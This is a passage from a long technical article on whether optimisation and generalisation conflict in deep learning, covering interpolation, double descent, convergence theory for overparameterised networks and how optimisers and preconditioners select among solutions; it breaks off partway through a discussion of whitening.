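# The tension between optimisation and generalisation in deep learning, and proposals to separate the two

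## What it means for optimisation and generalisation to conflict

A neural network is a mathematical function made of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function, most often the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Deep learning uses networks with many such layers. Training a network means searching for parameter values that make its outputs match a set of known examples, such as photographs with correct labels. This search is an optimisation problem. The network's users care about how it performs on examples outside that set, and a network that performs well on those is said to generalise.

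Optimisation and generalisation conflict if the choices that make it easier for a network to fit its training examples also tend to make it worse on new ones. Some researchers think this happens and have proposed ways to avoid it, while others think the conflict is slight or absent. They disagree partly because "conflict" covers two claims, one about the size of the network and one about the algorithm that trains it.

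### Training error, test error and the sources of error

The usual theory assumes that training examples and new cases come independently from one unknown probability distribution. A loss function $\ell$ scores each prediction $f(x)$ against the correct output $y$; in classification it can be 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The training error, or empirical risk, is the average loss over the $n$ training examples,

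$$E_n(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i),y_i),$$

and the expected risk $E(f)$ is the average loss over the whole distribution. Nobody can compute $E(f)$ without knowing the distribution, so practitioners estimate it by the test error, the average loss on examples that they kept out of training. The generalisation gap is the difference between a model's error on new data and its error on the training data. Empirical risk minimisation is the rule of choosing, from some family of models, the one with the lowest training error.

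Even perfect execution of that rule leaves some error, and real algorithms execute it imperfectly. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, split the total accordingly. Write $f^*$ for the best predictor of any kind, $f^*_{\mathcal F}$ for the best one in the chosen family $\mathcal F$, $f_n$ for the member of the family with the lowest training error, and $\tilde f_n$ for whatever the algorithm has reached when it stops. Then, on average over random draws of the training set,

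$$E(\tilde f_n)-E(f^*)=\underbrace{E(f^*_{\mathcal F})-E(f^*)}_{\text{approximation}}+\underbrace{E(f_n)-E(f^*_{\mathcal F})}_{\text{estimation}}+\underbrace{E(\tilde f_n)-E(f_n)}_{\text{optimisation}}.$$

Approximation error arises when the model family doesn't contain a good answer. Estimation error comes from fitting a finite sample rather than the whole distribution, and optimisation error comes from stopping short of the minimum. Enlarging the family lowers the approximation error but raises the estimation error. For a linear model with $d$ parameters and $n$ training examples, a standard bound on the estimation error scales as $\sqrt{d/n}$. More examples reduce the estimation error but take longer to process.

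When computing time limits training, a poor optimisation algorithm can give lower test error than a good one. Bottou and Bousquet compared algorithms on problems with a single minimum and found that the ones needing the most steps to reach it accurately gave the lowest test error for a fixed amount of time, because each step took so little time. With unlimited time this trade-off disappears, because every algorithm in their comparison reaches the same minimum.

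Large neural networks violate this scheme's assumption that $f_n$ is unique. If many members of the family share the lowest training error, the estimation error is undefined until we specify which one the algorithm returns. The simpler split of test error into training error plus generalisation gap does not help either. *The Deep Bootstrap Framework* (Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi, 2021) points out that any large enough network can reach a training error of about zero. The gap then makes up nearly all of the test error, and the split does not explain its size.

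### Overparameterised networks and interpolation

A network is overparameterised if it has more adjustable parameters than training examples, and underparameterised if it has fewer. Interpolation means fitting every training example exactly or to within a set tolerance. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) mentions $10^{-6}$ as a common tolerance when the outputs are numbers. A classifier interpolates if it labels every training example correctly.

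Even a simple network can interpolate its training data. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, proved that a two-layer ReLU network with $2n+d$ weights can reproduce any labels on $n$ points in $d$ dimensions. In the overparameterised case, infinitely many networks usually interpolate the data, and many of them predict badly on new data, as the survey *Compressive Sensing* (2026) notes. Similarly, when a system of linear equations has more unknowns than equations, the equations alone do not determine a single solution.

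### Gradient descent and its variants

Almost all training uses some form of gradient descent. The gradient $\nabla L(\theta)$ gives the direction in which the loss $L$ rises fastest as the parameters $\theta$ change, and the algorithm repeatedly steps the other way:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size or learning rate. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes the gradient on a small random subset of the data, a mini-batch, at each step. The number of examples in the mini-batch is the batch size, and smaller batches make the steps noisier. Momentum adds to each step a decaying sum of earlier gradients, which damps oscillation and speeds up progress along directions that stay consistent.

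Plain gradient descent uses one step size for all directions, so if the loss changes steeply in one direction, the steps must be small in all of them. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) describes the standard remedy, a preconditioner, which is a matrix that rescales the gradient before each step. Newton's method uses the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives, which takes too much computation for a large network. Adam, for years the default optimiser, instead divides each parameter's step by the typical size of its recent gradients, and adds momentum. Muon, a newer optimiser, adjusts the update to each weight matrix as a whole so that its strength is about the same in every direction in which it acts (technically, all its nonzero singular values become roughly one).

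An optimiser can favour some solutions that fit the data over others without any explicit penalty, which is called implicit bias. For example, suppose SGD starts from $w=0$ and fits a linear model $Xw=y$, where the rows of $X$ are the training inputs. Each step adds a multiple of some training input to $w$, so $w$ always has the form $X^\top\alpha$. If the model also interpolates, then $XX^\top\alpha=y$, which has exactly one solution when the training inputs are linearly independent. This gives the minimum-norm solution, the interpolating $w$ with the smallest Euclidean length. Zhang and colleagues give this derivation but warn against relying on it, because on a set of handwritten digits, a preprocessing step that halved the test error raised the norm of the solution from about 220 to 390.

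### The random-label experiment

The same paper reported the experiment that made generalisation a central puzzle of the field. Zhang and colleagues took CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, 50,000 of them for training, and replaced every training label with a random one, which left no relationship between images and labels to learn. They trained standard networks on the true labels and on the random ones, with the same optimiser and settings and no explicit regularisation (extra measures against overfitting, such as a penalty on large weights).

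| Network | Parameters | True labels: training / test accuracy | Random labels: training / test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100% / 85.75% | 100% / 9.78% |
| Small Alexnet | 1,387,786 | 100% / 76.07% | 99.82% / 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100% / 52.39% | 100% / 10.48% |

On ImageNet, which has over a million images in a thousand classes, a larger Inception network still fitted 95.20% of the random labels, with no settings retuned for the purpose.

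For the small Inception network, the generalisation gap is about 14 points with true labels and 90 with random ones. The network and optimiser are the same in both cases, so any explanation of the difference must involve the data. Classical bounds on the gap cannot explain it, because they depend on the capacity of the model family, roughly its ability to fit arbitrary labels, and here the capacity is evidently so large that the bounds allow any gap. Training on random labels took longer only by a small constant factor, so whatever makes these networks easy to train cannot be what makes them generalise.

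Researchers disagree about how much this overturned. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, reproduced the CIFAR-10 pattern with a Gaussian process, a much older kind of model, and argued that long-standing theory covers it. One such result gives each model $h$ a prior weight $P(h)$, fixed before anyone sees the data, and bounds the generalisation gap by a quantity that grows with $\sqrt{\log(1/P(h))/n}$. If the prior favours models with short descriptions, a trained network that compresses well gets a tight bound, even though its model family could have fitted noise. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, agree that the experiment refutes no theorem, since the classical guarantees never applied to families this large. They are more doubtful about explanations that appeal to the simplicity of individual models,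 which they think rest on an assumption nobody has argued for. Wilson seems right about the mathematics, but the bound does not explain why training should arrive at a compressible network.

### The size conflict and the optimiser conflict

On one account, optimisation and generalisation conflict over network size, because reliable training needs large networks while good generalisation needs small ones. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) call this a "tug of war" in *Component-based Sketching for Deep ReLU Nets*.

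*Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Safran and Shamir, 2017) illustrates the training half with a toy problem. A target network adds up the outputs of $k$ ReLU neurons, and a second network with $n$ neurons is trained to match it on random inputs. When $n=k$, a perfect match exists, but Safran and Shamir proved with a computer's help that for every $k$ from 6 to 20 there are also local minima where the error is above zero and every small change increases it. They then ran gradient descent from 1,000 random starting points for each combination of sizes. With $n=k$ it often got stuck, and more often as the networks grew. One extra neuron made this much rarer, and with two or more it never happened in their runs. *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2022) later proved that two extra neurons remove several infinite families of such minima.

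For the generalisation half, a curve fit is enough. Lavie and colleagues fit noisy samples of a smooth function with polynomials of increasing degree. With too few terms the polynomial misses the shape of the function. As terms are added the test error falls, then rises again as the fit begins to follow the noise, and it peaks where the number of terms equals the number of samples. (Beyond that point it falls a second time, the pattern called double descent.)

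Safran and Shamir measured error over the whole input distribution, so their problem has no finite training set. Their "larger" network is larger than the target network, but that doesn't establish whether it has more parameters than examples. With plentiful data, a network with two extra neurons would still be well within the underparameterised range. The example supports a need for some extra capacity, but the size conflict as Wang and colleagues state it requires much more.

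The optimiser conflict is the claim that, for a fixed network, optimisers that reduce training error faster tend to find solutions that generalise worse. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) gives a small example. The network has seven input channels and seven output channels, joined by a shared middle layer. Every channel pair has the same task, to map four symbols to four fixed vectors, but each input channel encodes the symbols differently. Training covers only 14 of the 49 pairs. SGD and a simplified version of Muon both fit those 14 perfectly, and Muon does so faster, but only the SGD network gives the right answers on the 35 unseen pairs. SGD found the structure common to the pairs, and its middle layer has an approximate rank of four, matching the four symbols. The Muon solution has a much higher effective rank, which the researchers interpret as a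 sign that it memorised each pair separately.

This is a demanding test, because unseen channel pairs are a different kind of input from the training data, whereas the generalisation gap usually refers to new examples of the same kind. An experiment on batch size in *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks (2026)* comes closer to the usual meaning. Networks trained with batches of 32 and of 2,048 all reached 100% training accuracy, but test accuracy was 2.25 percentage points higher with the small batches. The faster optimiser does not always do worse, however. Dragutinović and colleagues added a misleading pixel to images of digits. SGD relied on the pixel less than Muon did when it was faint, but Muon did better when it was bright.

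Solving one of these conflicts may not solve the other. A reliable way to train small networks would end the size conflict, but it would not settle which optimiser to use on a large network. The optimiser conflict is sharpest in overparameterised networks, where many different solutions fit the training data perfectly.

### The positions

Wang and colleagues accept that small networks generalise while large ones train well, and that existing theory does not reconcile the two. In practice, though, large networks often do both. Allen-Zhu, Li and Liang (2018), in *Learning and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks, Going Beyond Two Layers*, start from the observation that overparameterisation improves both training and test performance. They prove that, for networks of two and three layers, the number of examples needed can be almost independent of the network's size.

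Others emphasise the optimiser. In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue that the field has judged optimisers too much by speed, a habit carried over from problems with a single minimum. They would like researchers to design optimisers for the kind of solution each one reaches, because changing the optimiser can lead a neural network to a different solution.

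Madhow and Wang instead question whether generalisation depends on the optimiser favouring some solutions over others. They study a learner that draws its parameters uniformly at random from all the settings that fit the training data exactly, and prove that it generalises when a much smaller network could explain the data. On this view, generalisation comes mostly from the architecture, meaning the arrangement of the layers. The related volume hypothesis holds that settings that generalise well take up most of the region of parameter space that fits the data. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis (2026)* traces this hypothesis to earlier work that gave SGD's implicit bias only a secondary role.

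A last group of proposals would separate the two goals by design. Some keep gradient descent but constrain the parameters it can adjust. Wang and colleagues go further and fix the inner parts of the network in advance, leaving only a linear problem to solve. They call this method component-based sketching. Its main drawback, they concede, is that different learning tasks need different components, which someone has to choose.

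## The view that large networks train well and small ones generalise well

In the "tug of war" that Wang and colleagues describe, theorems that guarantee good generalisation mostly concern networks with fewer parameters than training examples, while theorems that guarantee successful training mostly concern networks with more. Lin, Wang and Zhou (2021) had already described the same inconsistency in *Generalization Performance of Empirical Risk Minimization on Over-parameterized Deep ReLU Nets* (the two papers share an author, Shao-Bo Lin), but they wrote that *provable* convergence needs overparameterisation. This leaves open whether the conflict lies in the networks themselves or only in what has been proved about them.

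### Why few parameters should help generalisation

The argument for small networks is the trade-off between approximation error and estimation error. Suppose the target function has $d$ inputs and smoothness $r$, which is roughly the number of derivatives it has. A suitable ReLU network of size $N$ can approximate the function to within about $N^{-r/d}$, so its squared approximation error is about $N^{-2r/d}$. With squared loss and $n$ noisy examples, the estimation error grows roughly as $N/n$. The two balance at

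$$N=n^{d/(2r+d)},\qquad\text{where both are about } n^{-2r/(2r+d)}.$$

No method can beat this rate by more than a constant factor for all such functions. With two inputs, $r=1$ and 10,000 examples, the formula gives $N=100$ if we ignore constants, far below the number of examples.

Lin and colleagues cite theorems in which deep ReLU networks of about this size reach the optimal rate, up to logarithmic factors. The theorems hold for any network that minimises training error within the family, so the algorithm only has to find one of them.

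Interpolating networks have no such guarantee that holds for every distribution. For any method of choosing an interpolating network, there is a distribution of inputs and a smooth target for which the network's expected squared error is at least 1/6, however many examples it has fitted. These distributions are unusual (they have no density), and mild assumptions rule them out, but methods with few parameters have guarantees without these assumptions.

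### Why extra parameters should help training

Theory gives much less reason to expect small networks to train well. *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization* (Allen-Zhu, Li and Song, 2018) cites a proof by Blum and Rivest, then about thirty years old, that fitting a neural network to data is NP-complete. So unless P equals NP, every algorithm is slow on some datasets. This is a worst-case result, and typical data could be much easier to fit.

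Gradient descent also often failed on Safran and Shamir's easier toy problem. When the trained network had as many neurons as the target, 0.3% of runs got stuck with six neurons, 34.6% with ten and 94% with twenty. Giving the trained network one extra neuron helped less as the target grew, with 0.1% of runs getting stuck for a target of eight neurons and 49.1% for a target of nineteen.

The local minima have a recognisable structure. In the six-neuron case, five of the trained neurons each nearly match a different target neuron. The sixth points largely away from the remaining target neuron, and the other five each compensate slightly.

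Networks used in practice provide similar evidence. In their separate paper on generalisation, Allen-Zhu and colleagues cite a finding that engineers can often compress a trained overparameterised network into a much smaller one without making it generalise worse, whereas training the small network directly gives worse results. This is perhaps the best evidence for the size conflict, because a good small network exists but direct training doesn't find it. Still, the compressed network does only about as well as the large one on new data, so the finding supports only the claim that large networks train well.

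For very wide networks, two groups proved in 2018 that the search succeeds. Du, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks*, follow the network's predictions instead of its weights. Let $u_t$ be the vector of predictions on the $n$ training examples after $t$ steps, and $y$ the vector of correct outputs. For small steps,

$$y-u_{t+1}\approx(I-\eta G_t)(y-u_t),$$

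where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Entry $(i,j)$ of the matrix $G_t$ is the inner product of two gradients, those of the predictions on examples $i$ and $j$ with respect to the parameters. It measures how far a step that corrects one example also moves the prediction on the other. In a very wide network each weight has to move only slightly to fit the data, so $G_t$ stays close to its starting value. If the smallest eigenvalue of that matrix is above zero, every component of the error shrinks by at least a constant factor per step, and the training error goes to zero.

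Allen-Zhu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for ReLU networks trained with SGD. They assume that any two training inputs are at least some distance $\delta$ apart, and they require a width polynomial in the number of examples, the depth and $1/\delta$. Near a random starting point, the loss of such a network is almost convex, so it has no bad local minima there.

The required widths are enormous. For a residual network (one whose layers add a correction to their input instead of replacing it) with $H$ layers and $n$ training examples, Du and colleagues require on the order of $n^4H^2$ neurons per layer. They put the requirement of Allen-Zhu, Li and Song at $n^{30}H^{30}$, though they warn that the different assumptions rule out a fair comparison. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so $n^4$ alone is about $6\times10^{18}$, whereas the small Inception network that memorised random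 labels on the same images had 1.6 million parameters in total. Allen-Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their polynomials may be too large for practical use, and attribute most of the excess to a worst-case treatment of the kink in the ReLU function.

These conditions, such as width $n^4$, are sufficient but not necessary, since the random-label experiment shows that much narrower networks can also fit their training data. The proofs also cover arbitrary labels, including random ones, so on their own they give no reason to expect good predictions on new data.

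### Double descent in a linear model

The usual reply to the bias-variance argument is that it describes only part of the curve. Belkin and colleagues named double descent in 2019, and Nakkiran and colleagues then found it in modern deep networks. A linear model is enough to see where the second descent comes from.

Suppose $y=x\cdot b+\text{noise}$, where $x$ has $p$ independent standard normal coordinates and the noise has variance $s^2$. We fit a coefficient vector $\hat b$ to $n$ examples by least squares, taking the minimum-norm solution when $p>n$. Since the coordinates are independent and have unit variance, the expected squared error on a new example is $|\hat b-b|^2+s^2$.

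When $p<n$, the error in $\hat b$ comes only from noise. If $X$ is the matrix whose rows are the training inputs, the expected squared error is $s^2$ times the expected trace of $(X^\top X)^{-1}$, which for Gaussian inputs is $p/(n-p-1)$. When $p>n$, the same calculation applies to $(XX^\top)^{-1}$, with $n$ and $p$ swapped:

$$\text{variance}=\begin{cases}s^2\,\dfrac{p}{n-p-1} & \text{if } p<n-1,\\[2ex] s^2\,\dfrac{n}{p-n-1} & \text{if } p>n+1.\end{cases}$$

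When the number of parameters $p$ is close to the number of training examples $n$, the training inputs barely vary in some directions, and the model can fit the noise only with huge coefficients in those directions. When $p$ is much larger than $n$, many solutions fit the noise, and the minimum-norm solution spreads it thinly across all the parameters.

This low variance has a price. When $p>n$, the examples carry information only about the part of $b$ that lies in the $n$-dimensional space spanned by the training inputs, and the minimum-norm solution sets the rest to zero. On average that space captures a fraction $n/p$ of $|b|^2$, which leaves a squared bias of $(1-n/p)|b|^2$. With $n=100$ the figures are:

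| Parameters $p$ | Variance | Squared bias | Total if $\lvert b\rvert^2=10s^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $1.0s^2$ | 0 | $1.0s^2$ |
| 90 | $10s^2$ | 0 | $10s^2$ |
| 110 | $11s^2$ | $0.09\lvert b\rvert^2$ | $12s^2$ |
| 150 | $2.0s^2$ | $0.33\lvert b\rvert^2$ | $5.4s^2$ |
| 1000 | $0.11s^2$ | $0.90\lvert b\rvert^2$ | $9.1s^2$ |

With this signal strength, the total error falls steeply past the threshold, reaches its lowest point near $p=150$, and then climbs towards $10s^2$, the error of a model that always predicts zero. The second descent is real, but here it never gets back to the error at $p=50$. (Each row is also a different problem, because the inputs gain coordinates along with the model.)

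Interpolation does badly in this example because every direction matters equally. Bartlett and colleagues showed in 2020 when a linear model can do better. The inputs must vary strongly in a few directions and weakly in far more directions than there are examples. If the signal lies in the strong directions, the minimum-norm solution can learn it there and spread the noise across the weak ones, where it hardly affects new predictions. In what they called benign overfitting, the model fits noisy data exactly, yet its excess error goes to zero as the data grows.

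The linear theory doesn't transfer directly to deep networks. Lin and colleagues point out that it concerns the conditions on the data under which the interpolating solution is good, but deep ReLU networks always have bad interpolating solutions as well, even when the data contains no noise.

### Good and bad solutions in the same network

Lin and colleagues construct a bad solution by putting a very narrow spike of the right height at each training input and making the network's output zero everywhere else. The network fits every training example, but its average error over the input space is at least half the average size of the target function.

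The good solution uses the same spikes. It starts from a small "teacher" network $g$ that generalises well, and overrides it in a tiny cube around each training input:

$$h(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i\,S(x-x_i)+g(x)\Big(1-\sum_{i=1}^{n}S(x-x_i)\Big),$$

where $S$ is 1 at the centre of its cube and 0 outside it. The new network $h$ fits all the examples exactly, noise included. Since the cubes can be as small as we like, its average error is almost the same as the teacher's. A ReLU network can carry out this construction, to any accuracy, if its first layer has at least about $n$ neurons and its depth and other layers are of order $\log n$. So Lin and colleagues could prove that large networks contain infinitely many interpolating solutions with nearly optimal error rates.

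This defence of large networks is weaker than it may appear. The good solution is good only because of the small network inside it, and the theorem does not provide a way to find such solutions. Lin and colleagues leave that task for later work. Wang and colleagues raise the same objection.

Lin and colleagues also trained networks to predict the quality scores of white wines from 11 inputs, with 3,265 training examples. A network with four hidden layers of 2,000 neurons each reached zero training error and a test error of 0.668 points (root mean square), slightly better than the 0.696 of the best conventional method they tried. A spike network they built by hand also had zero training error, but its test error was 5.931. Adam sometimes reached worse minima, depending on the learning rate and starting point, but never any as bad as the spikes. The researchers selected good runs to show that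 such runs exist, so the figures don't indicate how common they are.

On this task, the test error of networks of width 40 followed the classical pattern, falling and then rising as training continued. At width 2,000 it did not rise. Lin and colleagues classify the narrower networks as underparameterised, but each has about 5,400 parameters, well above the number of examples. These are again selected runs, but they suggest that a network may have to be far past the threshold before overfitting stops being a problem.

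### Guarantees for what gradient descent finds

Since good and bad solutions coexist, any useful guarantee has to cover the ones that training actually reaches. Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, prove one for very wide two-layer networks. Up to small terms, the expected loss on new data is at most

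$$\sqrt{\frac{2\,y^\top G^{-1}y}{n}},$$

where $G$ is now the limit of the matrix from the convergence proofs as the width grows. The width of the network does not appear in the bound, which anyone can compute from the training data before training starts. On two-class versions of MNIST (a set of handwritten digits) and CIFAR, it clearly separates true labels from random ones.

In this setting, easy training and good generalisation occur together. Gradient descent fits labels fastest when they align with the eigenvectors of $G$ that have large eigenvalues, and the same alignment makes $y^\top G^{-1}y$ small. True labels align this way much more than random ones do. However, the proof requires the smallest eigenvalue of $G$ to stay above zero, and later researchers have criticised this as a strong assumption because that eigenvalue tends to zero as the training set grows.

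Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification*, replace it with an assumption about margins. At the random starting point, they give each example a feature vector, the gradient of the network's output with respect to all the weights. The inner products of these vectors form the neural tangent kernel, or NTK. The data is NTK-separable with margin $\gamma$ if a single unit-length direction in this feature space puts every training example on the correct side by at least $\gamma$. For a network with $H$ hidden layers, the expected loss on new data, averaged over the steps of training, is then of order

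$$\frac{H^6}{n\gamma^2}$$

up to logarithmic factors. The dependence on $n$ and $\gamma$ is essentially the best possible. Earlier results for deep networks either shrank only as $1/\sqrt n$ or required smooth activation functions and grew exponentially with depth.

The conditions are demanding. All inputs must have length one, and the width must be at least of order $n^3H^{16}d/\gamma^8$. With three hidden layers, the factor $H^{16}$ alone is 43 million. The margin $\gamma$ matters most, because the bound depends on the data through it. A wide enough network can separate even random labels, but nobody can predict random labels, so their margin must shrink with $n$ fast enough to make the bound useless.

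Li and colleagues tested the rate on a problem in which the label depends on only two of the $d$ input coordinates and $1/\gamma$ is of order $d$. The test error of two-layer networks was close to $0.15d^2/n$, which has the predicted form. The networks had 128 neurons, far below the width the theorem requires, so the width condition probably reflects the method of proof more than the behaviour of networks. The experiment did not test the dependence on depth.

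### Networks that stop short of interpolation

All these results assume that a large network ends up fitting its training data. Boursier and Flammarion (2025), in *Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, found a case where it doesn't and generalises better as a result. The target is a linear function of $d$ inputs plus noise. They prove that if the number of examples $n$ is at least of order $d^3\log d$, gradient descent from small initial weights converges to nearly the ordinary least-squares fit, whatever the network's width. The network's training error stays above the global minimum, but its excess error on new data is only of order $d/n$.

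The explanation lies in the first phase of training, when neurons with tiny initial weights turn towards certain directions before they grow. There can be many such directions when examples are few, but with enough examples the directions are close to those for the true distribution, which in this problem has only two, opposite to each other. Every neuron aligns with one or the other, so a network with thousands of neurons behaves as if it had two. Two neurons can fit the linear trend but not the noise.

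This is compatible with the convergence proofs, in which enough width guarantees zero training error, because the proofs use initial weights large enough that they barely have to move, whereas Boursier and Flammarion use a much smaller scale. So width alone does not guarantee that gradient descent reaches a global minimum.

The theorem also requires a symmetric input distribution that avoids a band around one hyperplane, and a special choice of initial weights. Boursier and Flammarion dropped both restrictions in their experiments. Their network had five inputs and 10,000 neurons, or 60,000 parameters. It interpolated small training sets and had a much higher test error on them than least squares. It stopped interpolating at around 3,000 examples, and from then on its test error was only slightly above that of least squares. At 5,000 examples, 91% of the neurons pointed almost exactly along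 the least-squares direction or its opposite, compared with 31% at 500.

Below the threshold, this network shows tempered overfitting, in which the excess error levels off above zero as data grows, whereas in catastrophic overfitting it grows without limit. Above the threshold, the network does well because it fails to minimise its training error. Benign overfitting can't explain this improvement, because it requires the input dimension to grow and here the dimension is fixed.

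### How much of the size conflict survives

Whether a network must be large to train well depends on what "training well" means. Fitting noisy examples exactly does require roughly as many parameters as examples, almost by definition. But the classical argument for small networks requires only that training reach the lowest error a small network can achieve, and in Safran and Shamir's experiments two extra neurons were enough for that.

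Provable training also does not always require more parameters than examples. Li and colleagues list guarantees for two-layer networks, by Ji and Telgarsky and more recently by Lei and colleagues, in which the required width depends on the margin $\gamma$ and only logarithmically on the number of examples $n$. If the margin stays fixed as the data grows, the examples eventually outnumber the parameters, and gradient descent still provably reaches low error on both training data and new data. Boursier and Flammarion's theorem covers narrow networks as well as wide ones. These results concern shallow networks and favourable data. Wang and colleagues are right that theory still has no comparable results for small deep networks in general. There is real evidence that small networks are hard to train, but it does not show that the difficulty begins when the parameters become fewer than the examples.

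The claim about generalisation has held up less well. A low parameter count still gives the safest guarantee when nothing is known about the data, and networks close to the interpolation threshold can have much higher test error because they fit noise. Far beyond the threshold, however, the number of parameters predicts test error poorly. The wine network and the hand-built spikes both had zero training error but differed in which of the many possible solutions they represented.

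## The view that the optimiser determines how well the solution generalises

If many networks fit the training data exactly and some of them predict badly, the optimiser is the obvious candidate for what selects among them. Pascanu and colleagues argue that the optimiser also limits what an architecture can learn in practice, because training may never reach a function that the network could represent. They think size alone can't explain why large networks generalise. One popular explanation is that a larger network has more minima, so there is usually one near the small starting weights, and training ends there. This explanation holds only if the optimiser moves in small local steps, since another kind of search could end up far away.

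The theory behind this view comes partly from linear regression, where we can calculate which solution each optimiser reaches. The rest comes from work on stability, which measures how much a trained model depends on any single training example.

### How a preconditioner selects a solution

The earlier derivation of the minimum-norm solution, for a linear model $Xw=y$ trained from $w=0$, also works with a fixed preconditioner $P$. Every step now adds a vector of the form $PX^\top a$, so the weights always have the form $w=PX^\top\alpha$. Once the model fits the data, $XPX^\top\alpha=y$, and so

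$$w_P=PX^\top(XPX^\top)^{-1}y.$$

The inverse exists if $P$ is positive definite and the training inputs are linearly independent. Setting $P=I$ gives plain gradient descent and the minimum-norm solution. Any other $P$ gives the interpolating weights with the smallest value of $w^\top P^{-1}w$. This holds because any change $v$ to $w_P$ that preserves the fit satisfies $Xv=0$. The cross term $v^\top P^{-1}w_P$ then equals $(Xv)^\top\alpha$, which is zero, so the change can only increase $w^\top P^{-1}w$. The choice of preconditioner therefore determines which norm the solution minimises. *When Does Preconditioning Help or Hurt Generalization?* (Amari, Ba and colleagues, 2020) points out that momentum and random mini-batches lead to the same $w_P$, because they only combine the same gradients differently.

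A single training example can show the effect. Let the input be $x=(2,1)$ and the correct output $y=5$, so any weights with $2w_1+w_2=5$ fit perfectly. Gradient descent always moves along $(2,1)$ and reaches $w=(2,1)$. Sign descent, a simplified relative of Adam, uses only the sign of each gradient component, so it moves both weights by equal amounts and reaches $(5/3,\,5/3)$. The formula gives the same answer when $P$ is diagonal with entries $1/2$ and $1$, since this $P$ turns $(2,1)$ into $(1,1)$.

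On the new input $(1,-1)$, gradient descent predicts 1 and sign descent predicts 0. If the true weights are $(2,1)$, the right answer is 1 and gradient descent is exact. If the true weights are $(1,3)$, which fit the training example equally well, the right answer is $-2$, so sign descent is off by 2 and gradient descent by 3. Which optimiser is better depends on the true weights, and we can't tell from the training data because both have zero training error in either case.

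With several training examples, the gradient usually changes direction during training, and the preconditioner that sign descent implicitly applies changes with it, so the formula no longer holds. For the same reason, Amari and colleagues' theory does not cover many adaptive optimisers.

### When preconditioning helps and when it hurts

Amari and colleagues analyse average behaviour over random problems of this kind. They compare gradient descent with natural gradient descent, which in linear regression uses $P=\Sigma^{-1}$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs over the whole distribution. Natural gradient descent takes larger steps in directions where the inputs vary little. It finds the interpolating solution that minimises $w^\top\Sigma w$, which is the model's average squared output if the inputs have mean zero. Gradient descent instead finds the interpolating solution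 with the smallest weights.

Their calculation lets the number of weights $d$ and the number of examples $n$ grow together, with $d/n$ fixed at some $\gamma>1$. If the label noise has variance $s^2$, the variance part of the test error is at least $s^2/(\gamma-1)$ for every preconditioner they consider. Natural gradient descent achieves this minimum, which is $2s^2$ with 1.5 weights per example. The double-descent example also had the minimum variance, because its inputs already varied equally in all directions. Natural gradient descent is therefore the better choice when noise dominates the error.

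The bias depends on the target, and is smallest when the preconditioner scales the step in each direction in proportion to the expected squared size of the true weight in that direction. If the true weights are about equally large in all directions, plain gradient descent has the smallest bias. If they are largest where the inputs vary least, natural gradient descent has a lower bias than plain gradient descent, as in the small example above, where the weights $(1,3)$ give the smaller input the larger weight. Amari and colleagues describe this as a no-free-lunch result, because the best choice depends on the true weights, which nobody knows in advance in practice.

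The target may also contain a part that the model cannot represent. They show in one case, and expect more generally, that this part acts like extra label noise, which again favours natural gradient descent.

They tested these predictions on small ReLU networks trained to imitate a "teacher" network. With 80 hidden neurons and 1,024 examples, adding noise to the labels raised gradient descent's test error faster than natural gradient descent's. When the teacher was a larger network of a different design, natural gradient descent had the lower test error once the teacher had trained for long enough. At some noise levels, a preconditioner between those of the two methods did better than either. One way to get such a preconditioner is damping, which adds a multiple of the identity matrix to the curvature matrix before inverting it. Practitioners already do this to keep the inversion stable.

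What these results imply for the optimiser conflict depends on the data used to estimate curvature. Natural gradient descent as defined here needs the covariance of the whole distribution, which Amari and colleagues estimated for their networks from 100,000 unlabelled examples. Many practical second-order methods use only the training examples. In linear regression, the preconditioner is then something like $(X^\top X+\lambda I)^{-1}$, which keeps the weights in the space spanned by the training inputs, so these methods reach the same minimum-norm solution as gradient descent, but sooner. Consistent with this, the test error in the network experiments moved towards that of gradient descent as the researchers used fewer unlabelled examples.

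A faster optimiser can reduce the test error sooner. Amari and colleagues studied kernel regression, which is linear regression on a possibly infinite set of features. They showed that a mixture of gradient descent and natural gradient descent, stopped at the right time, reaches the best possible error rate in about $\log n$ steps, where $n$ is the number of training examples. Gradient descent alone needs a number of steps that grows as a power of $n$. The mixture uses the covariance of the whole data distribution, which is unknown in practice, so it cannot be run exactly as described.

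### What whitening removes

Wadia, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) are more pessimistic in *Whitening and Second Order Optimization Both Make Information in the Dataset Unusable*. Whitening is a linear transformation that removes correlations between inputs and gives them equal variance in every direction in which they vary. It usually speeds up training. In linear regression with squared loss, a Newton step on the original data changes the predictions exactly as a gradient step on whitened data does, so the researchers treat whitening and second-order optimisation together.

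Their theorem covers any network whose first layer is fully connected and starts from random weights with no preferred direction, whatever the later layers and loss function. Rotating all the inputs together doesn't change how such a network behaves on average. Gradient descent can therefore use the inputs only through their pairwise inner products, which form the matrix $K=XX^\top$.

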